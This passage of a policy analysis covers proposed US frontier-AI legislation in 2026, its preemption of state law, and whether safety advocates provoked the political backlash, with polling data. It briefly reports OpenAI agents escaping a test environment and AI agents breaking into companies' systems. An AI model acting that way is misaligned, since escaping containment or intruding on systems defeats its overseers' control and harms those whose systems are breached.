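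Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft a "disastrous proposal" that did nothing about discrimination, fraud, deepfakes or harm to young people, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. This criticism was too harsh, since the draft raised penalties for fraud committed with AI, and states could have kept most of their own laws on these subjects because those laws regulate how AI is used.

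The group had better reason to worry about where development ends and use begins. If a state prohibited chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, a company could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers. But if it had to retrain the model, it could argue in court that the state was regulating development. The word "specifically" in the draft would count against that argument, though the state would still have to pay lawyers to contest it.

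Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far and a serious attempt to handle its risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". But he said Congress should not pass it as written, because it preempted too much state law and gave federal officials too little power. He thought a similar bill that fixed both problems would be an excellent first step.

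### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced something close to that in the House. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dropped the workforce provisions and focused on catastrophic risk. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited OpenAI's disclosure, made that week, that its agents had escaped a test environment. In June she had mainly warned that 50 different state laws would make the country fall behind China.

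The FRONTIER Act would regulate companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, in three tiers:

- All of them must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours.
- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
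- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed IVO to judge, at least every six months, whether their safety measures are adequate.

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Florida Republican Scott Franklin said the bill would affect only a handful of companies and leave startups alone. That is true of nearly all startups, but not of those most important to large investors. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and a billion dollars of spending would avoid the main duties of SB 53 but would be subject to those of the FRONTIER Act.

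The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks, limiting companies' freedom to write their own promises. Auditors could not have a financial interest in the developer, and their pay could not depend on what they found. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The developer would still choose and pay the IVO, but the risk of losing its license would give the IVO a reason to be strict.

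Adequate protection is harder to define. The bill calls protection against catastrophe acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten, because nobody has good data on such disasters. A model with $1 trillion in expected benefits would pass even with a 5% chance of the same disaster, which most voters probably wouldn't call acceptable.

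### The power to stop a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. Congress would receive every order. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

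This is much stronger than anything in SB 53. It would also give companies protections that Anthropic lacked in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make it withdraw two models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), no federal official could restrict a frontier model for imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. An administration could try to avoid the limits by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

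### Which state laws would fall

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchasing. This wording seems to leave in place California's law on training data, which the June draft would have overridden. It might also allow a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, since such a ban is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports.

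Trahan's summary says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The word "new" makes this less clear, because it could mean duties that states adopt later or any duty that goes beyond the federal one. The sponsors had narrowed the June provision but apparently made it permanent, since the summary gives no end date for the preemption.

State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules if they opted in. If the US Attorney General sued a company first, a state could not sue over the same violations while that case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would pause its case, which could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore take over a strong state case and settle it for a small sum.

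Several critics of the June draft changed their minds. Daniel King of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, who wanted Congress to pass the new bill, quoted Bullock calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Encode's Nathan Calvin called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill was an improvement, but still opposed the preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but a company can break its own rules for months without causing one. It also dropped the June draft's protections against retaliation.

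King also found two gaps. First, the top tier requires both spending and revenue, so a laboratory could spend far more than $10 billion without reaching it if it had not yet earned any revenue. Second, the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although better training methods may produce dangerous models with less computing. Gavin Newsom had made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047.

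Another critic doubted that the government could carry out the plan. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* contrasts the Under Secretary's long list of duties with the single sentence creating the position. The bill gives that official 180 days to write three sets of rules, including one for licensing and overseeing IVOs, an industry that hardly exists. The June draft had at least authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do similar work.

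### The advocates raise their demands

On September 16, the same week as Trump's attacks on AI "doomerism", a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), described advanced AI as a catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risk to humanity.

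The signatories included the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. None of the published statements against the Cruz-Blackburn compromise in 2025 had mentioned catastrophe. Groups that had opposed preemption on child safety and consumer protection grounds were now willing to oppose it over the risk of extinction too.

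### After the election

Once Democrats had won Congress, Trahan had less need to compromise over preemption. In November she revised the FRONTIER Act so that states could keep stronger laws and federal officials could order developers to correct problems even when no catastrophe was imminent. Under the July text, an IVO could recommend corrections, but the Secretary could suspend a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Letting states keep stronger laws removes much of what the bill offered to people who had supported it mainly to get a single national rule.

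On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said it left room for Utah to write its own safeguards. About nine months earlier, the White House had pressed Utah's legislators to drop a safety bill.

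Meanwhile, senators disagreed over whether to create a new committee for AI. The dispute mattered because a committee can rewrite a bill or never vote on it. A new committee could take some control over AI legislation from the Commerce Committee, which had produced the Senate's version of the moratorium in 2025.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the position furthest from preemption. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a company build a more powerful model if it manages the risks.

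Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems people already use. The bill's list of precursors makes this a serious problem, but without such a list the ban would be hard to enforce, because officials would have to wait until someone had built the system it was meant to prevent. Casar seems to have recognized that the full ban could not pass soon. In November he named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders again called for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

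### What preemption's supporters gained and conceded

| | Moratorium, House version (May 2025) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (July 2026) | SAFE AI Act outline (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of preemption | 10 years | 3 years | No end date given | States may adopt stronger rules |
| State laws that fall | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Laws specifically on AI development | Frontier rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | No stronger state protections |
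| Federal duties in their place | None | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | The same in three tiers, plus emergency orders | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders |
| Who enforces them | Nobody | US and state attorneys general | The same, plus the Commerce Department | Federal government; details to come |
| Position in early December 2026 | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act on frontier safety | In House committees, with Trahan's revisions proposed | No bill text yet |

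Supporters of preemption gained Democratic partners. Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia sponsored a bill that would override some state AI laws, and some safety advocates praised it. To win this backing, preemption's supporters stopped trying to override state laws on discrimination, deepfakes, children and most other subjects. They also accepted federal audits and a power to take a model off the market, terms that would have alarmed opponents of SB 1047 in 2024.

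The remaining preemption would probably spare developers little more than paperwork, because the three states' frontier laws are so similar. The July bill's preemption was valuable to companies mainly because it would also have protected them from future state requirements. Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI outline would remove that protection and keep the federal duties.

Congress had passed none of the bills, so these concessions had no legal force. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on July 23 and no later action. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Trump could also veto any bill a Democratic Congress sends him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the election could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state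 laws.

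## Did the advocates' influence cause the backlash?

Political scientists have long studied how one group's organizing provokes another to organize. Their theories suggest what the opposition to AI safety advocates should have looked like if the advocates provoked it, though they don't settle who was right about AI.

### What the theories predict

In 1951 David Truman argued that interest groups form when economic or political change disturbs people's lives and makes them notice what they have in common. A new group can then disturb other people, who organize in turn. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker 1983) describes the result as waves of group formation that continue until the system is stable again.

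If Truman was right, each side should have organized soon after the other threatened it. Public First fits this well, because its founders set it up in November 2025 to counter Leading the Future, which was then three months old. Leading the Future fits less well, because although it began eight weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws, safety advocates had only a small part in that defeat.

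Mancur Olson objected in 1965 that people with a common interest often don't organize, because each benefits whether or not he pays. This is a smaller obstacle for investors like Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who have stakes in so many AI companies that giving $25 million each might have been worthwhile even if nobody else paid. Walker's own survey of 564 national associations found that starting and maintaining a group depended even more on raising money from outsiders than on recruiting members. The survey left out companies and unions and predates super PACs, but its finding describes both sides of the AI fight. A group's founding date may therefore show when a rich donor decided to fund it, which could be long after people became angry.

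David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg studied movements that provoke opposing movements, as the campaign for abortion rights did. According to Simin Fadaee's summary of their 1996 theory in *Women's Movements and Countermovements* (edited by Derichs and Fennert, 2014), a countermovement is likely if the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten somebody's interests, and the threatened people can find political allies. The opposition is more likely to last if it can present the dispute as a clash of values, as the Pentagon did with its slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

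This theory correctly predicts that opposition would grow once Trump took office and gave the investors an ally. It also implies that opposition should shrink when a movement stops winning, which did not happen in 2025. By May, Trump had repealed Biden's reporting rule and no state had enacted a frontier safety law, yet House Republicans then passed the broadest measure, the ten-year moratorium. Opponents seem to have been most ambitious when they had the most power, even though the advocates had little.

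Patashnik, who looks at policies rather than movements, argues that a sustained backlash requires motives, means and opportunities. Opportunities are plentiful in the United States, because a group that loses in a statehouse can try Congress, the courts or the White House, and opponents of state AI laws tried all three. On this account, the advocates could have supplied at most the motive. Venture capital and technology fortunes supplied the means, and the 2024 election provided the best opportunity.

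Mallory SoRelle, a political scientist at Duke who reviewed Patashnik's book, doubts that "backlash" is the right word when interest groups fight a proposed policy to protect their resources. She suggests reserving it for the reactions of people who feel they are losing status. By her definition, the campaign against SB 1047 was mostly ordinary lobbying. Andreessen's manifesto, with its list of enemies, fits her definition better, as do the attacks on effective altruism, which were about whose values should guide the country.

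These theories are all hard to test because they count threats that people merely expect. If Andreessen attacks the advocates before they win anything, the attack can still be called backlash on the grounds that he expected the win. The backlash thesis is worth testing only if it excludes expected gains that opponents didn't mention at the time.

### The rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What doesn't fit |
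|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' influence | Opponents concentrate on frontier safety rules and the people behind them | The attacks on SB 53, Alex Bores and effective altruism | The moratorium covered nearly all state AI laws |
| Commercial interest | Companies fight any costly rule, whoever proposes it | Large trade groups opposed SB 1047 as soon as Scott Wiener unveiled it | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
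| Change of party | Republicans undo what Democrats did | Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day | Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Republican governors opposed the moratorium |
| Competition with China | Opponents resist rules that slow American developers, but support chip controls | Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown | The administration attacked a Colorado law on hiring and lending |
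| Free-market belief | Opponents resist new rules of every kind | The Club for Growth and the R Street Institute supported preemption | The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models |

These explanations can all be partly true. A senator may take money from investors, distrust regulators and worry about China, and even he may not know which decided his vote.

Competition with China is the hardest to assess, because it is both a sincere worry and a convenient argument. Someone who cared mainly about beating China would want to restrict its access to advanced chips, and the AI Action Plan proposed tighter export controls. But one of the administration's grievances against Anthropic was Dario Amodei's criticism of its chip export policy, and a group of conservative influencers attacked a bill to restrict chip sales. At least some opponents probably cited China only against regulation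 they already found inconvenient.

Free-market belief explains the think tanks' positions much better than it explains those of the White House, which went against free-market principles when it took a company's models off the market. The trade groups that supported Anthropic in court followed those principles more consistently.

### What opponents said, and when

Opponents' explanations changed with their audience. In 2023, critics in the technology industry talked about doomers and regulatory capture, mostly to their peers. Supporters of the moratorium, who needed votes in the Senate, hardly mentioned safety advocates. Within months, Leading the Future and David Sacks were blaming the advocates again.

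Opponents seem to have brought up the advocates when doing so was useful to them, so their accusations are weak evidence for or against the idea that the advocates' influence caused the backlash. Statements against the speaker's own interests are the most believable, like Amodei's 2024 letter blaming supporters of SB 1047 for some of the opposition.

Verbal attacks followed the advocates' successes quite closely. Andreessen's first essay came a week after the extinction statement, Sacks's accusation came two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and Trump called AI takeover a hoax within days of the industry's calls for a slowdown. The most ambitious actions coincided instead with a legislative opportunity and a legal deadline. House Republicans wrote the moratorium when they had a tax bill that could pass without Democratic votes, and xAI sued Colorado less than three months before the state's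 law was due to take effect.

The campaigns against SB 1047 and Bores are exceptions. In both, opponents put substantial money or effort into stopping a measure that safety advocates wanted, while the measure was pending or its author was running for office.

### Colorado's discrimination law

Safety advocates did not lead the push for Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but opponents still fought it hard. Trump singled it out in his December 2025 executive order, and the Justice Department backed xAI's lawsuits against it and against Minnesota's ban on fake nude images, which is also unrelated to extinction risk.

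This is strong evidence that the administration's campaign was not mainly about the advocates. But the department may have targeted Colorado's law first because it was probably easier to defeat in court than SB 53.

A defender of the backlash thesis could also argue that the advocates indirectly caused the opposition to Colorado's law. After SB 1047 made investors fear state legislatures, they may have stopped caring who was behind each law. This is possible, but the administration objected to Colorado's law over ideological bias, a complaint Republicans had also made about Biden's order.

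Opponents who could choose their targets behaved differently. Leading the Future first targeted the legislator who wrote New York's frontier safety law, rather than one who had worked on discrimination. The White House privately pressed Utah's Republicans to drop a bill very similar to SB 53. These cases suggest that the advocates' laws added some hostility, at least from late 2025, to a campaign that would have existed without them.

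### The crypto industry's campaign

The cryptocurrency industry faced regulators, consumer groups and hostile senators, but no equivalent of the AI safety movement, with its dozens of philanthropically funded congressional fellows. Crypto companies and their investors still built Fairshake, the super PAC network that Leading the Future copied.

The crypto campaign was also bigger. In the 2026 elections, crypto groups spent more than twice as much as all AI groups combined, including those that wanted more regulation. If it took safety advocates to provoke technology investors into a campaign like this, the crypto campaign would have been smaller than the AI one.

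One reasonable objection to the comparison is that regulators were already suing crypto companies, while AI developers faced very few binding rules in the United States in 2025. The AI investors may therefore have needed another reason to spend so much. Fear of the advocates could be that reason, but so could the size of their investments, because even a small chance of a costly rule is worth fighting if hundreds of billions of dollars depend on it.

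Fairshake's success in 2024 is another reason to doubt that the advocates' influence caused the backlash. Fadaee quotes Mayer Zald and Bert Useem on the "demonstration effect", by which a movement shows its opponents that organizing works. The AI investors did not need to learn this from the safety advocates, because some of the investors had helped pay for Fairshake.

The smaller dispute over California's net neutrality rules also suggests that the advocates' influence did not cause the backlash. The administration used broadband funding against the rules, as it had threatened to do over AI laws, even though effective altruists had nothing to do with net neutrality.

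Unlike crypto's campaign, the AI fight has an ideological villain. The Pentagon posted a slogan against the advocates' philosophy, which it never did to bank regulators. This ideological part of the backlash does seem to depend on the advocates.

### The same years without the advocates

To test the strong version of the backlash thesis, we have to imagine the same years without the advocates, which is hard because they helped create the industry that now opposes them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about the danger of extinction from AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Without that worry, there might have been no OpenAI, and probably no Anthropic.

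If the same companies had existed but nobody had lobbied about AI catastrophe after 2022, Trump would almost certainly still have repealed Biden's AI order. Republicans would probably still have tried to preempt state laws, since very few of those laws concerned frontier models. Investors who had just succeeded with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, would probably have built a similar one for AI, perhaps a year later or with less money.

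But without the advocates, there would have been no SB 1047 for startups and their investors to unite against in 2024, no RAISE Act for Bores to write, and no movement with a strange name and one dominant donor for Sacks to accuse of conspiracy. Politicians would have argued over discrimination, deepfakes, children and copyright instead. The evidence therefore supports the weaker version of the thesis, in which the advocates changed when some of the opposition came and what it attacked, and gave it much of its vocabulary. It is harder to say how much they added to the opposition's funding. Leading the Future's allies cited Anthropic's support for state laws as one reason for the group's funding, but that doesn't show what its donors would have given otherwise.

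### What the advocates think they got wrong

In February 2025, six days after Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the movement's methods had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, and safety advocates could explain it to them and warn them about its risks. By 2025 politicians thought they understood it. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, so the advocates no longer seemed neutral.

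Leicht thought a cause needs voters who care about it, a party that has adopted it, or a proposal with so few drawbacks that both parties will quietly pass it. AI safety had none of these. People told pollsters that they liked safety rules but ranked other issues far higher. The cause was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation", but Democrats weren't campaigning on it, and its proposals could seem to have large drawbacks to anyone who feared losing to China. He traced the lack of voters to the movement's choice to be an elite one, which it inherited from effective altruism.

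He also warned that calling the same agenda "AI security" would fool nobody unless the advocates gave up some of their demands. He was also wary of what he called poisoned wins in state legislatures. If safety advocates supported broad AI bills, he expected opponents to blame them for every unpopular clause, and he advised against "gearing up for another SB-1047-style fight" in California. In a follow-up a week later in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, he argued that a more varied set of safety groups could take more risks and would be harder to attack all at once.

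His prediction about blame came true within eight months, when Sacks held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state laws that the company had mostly not written. His advice about the states looks worse. He doubted that state laws would matter enough to justify the political damage, but SB 53 became the model for New York's law and much of Illinois's, and in 2026 members of both parties wrote bills that would make similar duties federal law. The advocates would have had much less to bargain with if they had stayed out of California. He was also too pessimistic about Democrats, several of whom were sponsoring frontier safety bills by 2026.

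Others in the field made similar complaints. According to Transformer, 17 prominent AI safety experts surveyed around 2024 about their community's mistakes mainly answered that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the community put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals. He added that outsiders can't easily tell good intentions from a desire for power when both lead to the same behavior. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared AI companies to oil companies whose founders were all deeply worried about climate change, and said you might suspect something had gone wrong.

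Both remarks partly explain why the capture accusation was so persuasive. Outsiders saw members of a small network fund researchers, place staff in Congress and invest in an AI company while asking people to trust their motives. Those motives may well have been good, but outsiders had little reason to assume so.

### The case for a broad public movement, and the case against

Some advocates concluded that they needed ordinary people on their side. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that whoever turned up in organized numbers would shape the result. He thought people would turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, but not because of conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco. The protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple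 of hundred people at most, which supports his view. So does a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI.

Leicht disagreed. He thought a movement that took on every issue would eventually drop extinction, the reason for starting it, and might waste the advocates' two real assets, their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. A bigger movement is also harder to control, and one violent person linked to it can do more damage to its cause than many careful policy papers can repair. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb thrown at Sam Altman's house. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted messages in a forum run by the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

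The events of late 2026 partly supported each side. Consumer groups, child-safety groups and a conservative family institute signed the September letter calling AI a catastrophic risk, so a broad coalition could still talk about that risk. But few of the voters who rejected data centers in November were thinking about dangerous models.

### Would a quieter movement have met less opposition?

If Leicht's criticism is right, the advocates should probably have picked fewer fights. They could reply that a quieter movement would have won less and met opposition anyway.

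A good deal of evidence supports this. The movement began quietly, and its least public work caused some of the worst suspicion. The Horizon fellows and RAND's licensing proposal looked sinister partly because few people had heard of them before Politico's reports. Milder bills also drew opposition. Sacks attacked Anthropic over SB 53, and opponents fought Colorado's law even though extinction was not part of the debate.

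The reply goes too far if it means that the advocates' behavior makes no difference. Newsom signed the milder bill, and OpenAI said it could accept it. Illinois passed its law almost unanimously. The Trump administration adopted parts of the advocates' technical agenda on national security grounds. A movement that had asked only for those things might have got them with little trouble.

But it would then have had no safety laws. Whether that would have been worse depends mainly on how dangerous AI is. The quiet approach is preferable if companies will manage the risk well with some government research. But if competition will lead them to neglect safety, advocates have to accept a fight with them at some point.

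### Did the attacks change public opinion?

Until September 2026, the opposition had come from investors, companies and officials. The administration also tried to bring in the public with its campaign that month, but it may have failed. Nolan and Forlini, writing on September 23, thought anti-AI feeling had grown since the campaign began. They cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

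Other polls from the same month found similar worry.

- The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.
- Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned, according to Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*.
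- An Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21 found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) has the breakdown.

These polls can't be combined to show a trend because they asked different questions. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance of extinction might well be "somewhat concerned" about it and still not call the risk "moderate". Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may worry only about their job.

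The answers a survey offers also affect its results. Roser compared five surveys for *Our World in Data* and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, but the numbers varied with the wording. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. If Pew had removed the middle answer and those people had split evenly, the more-excited share would have tripled to about 27% without anyone changing their mind.

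Two surveys track opinion by repeating the same questions over several years. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the "more concerned" share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved, and was 52% again in late June 2026. In the annual survey by Bentley University and Gallup, attitudes improved for two years before the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, as Semafor reported. Gallup (2026) found the shift especially marked among young adults. That survey came out in July, so at least some of the shift came before Trump called the fear of AI a hoax.

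If concern did rise after mid-September, something other than the attacks may have caused it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, and news about AI agents breaking into companies' systems all reached the public in the same few weeks or shortly before. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) mentions the executives' warnings and the fights over data centers in that fall's campaigns. Trump was also responding to the warnings, so anyone who heard his attacks had probably heard the warnings too, and a poll can't separate their effects.

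The attacks could have worked even while concern was rising. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were worried at the start of September, and that the warnings alone would have raised both figures by ten points, but Trump's posts canceled the effect among Republicans. By the end of the month, 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans would be worried. If the parties were equal in size, the total would have risen from 55% to 60%. The attacks would have had the effect Trump wanted among his own voters, but a journalist who saw the total rise would conclude that they had backfired.

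The gap between the parties in the YouGov poll fits this story, but Republicans may have been less worried all along. To find out, a pollster would need to have asked the same question in August. Even then, with two polls the size of AP-NORC's, a change of less than about four points could be chance. In a better test, an experiment, researchers would show Trump's posts to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then ask everyone about AI.

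The polls show that the attacks had not persuaded most Americans by late September. Most Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. In another 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats.

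These questions were about AI, not safety advocates, and somebody can want strict rules and still think effective altruists are creepy. Voters hadn't turned to the Democrats on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.
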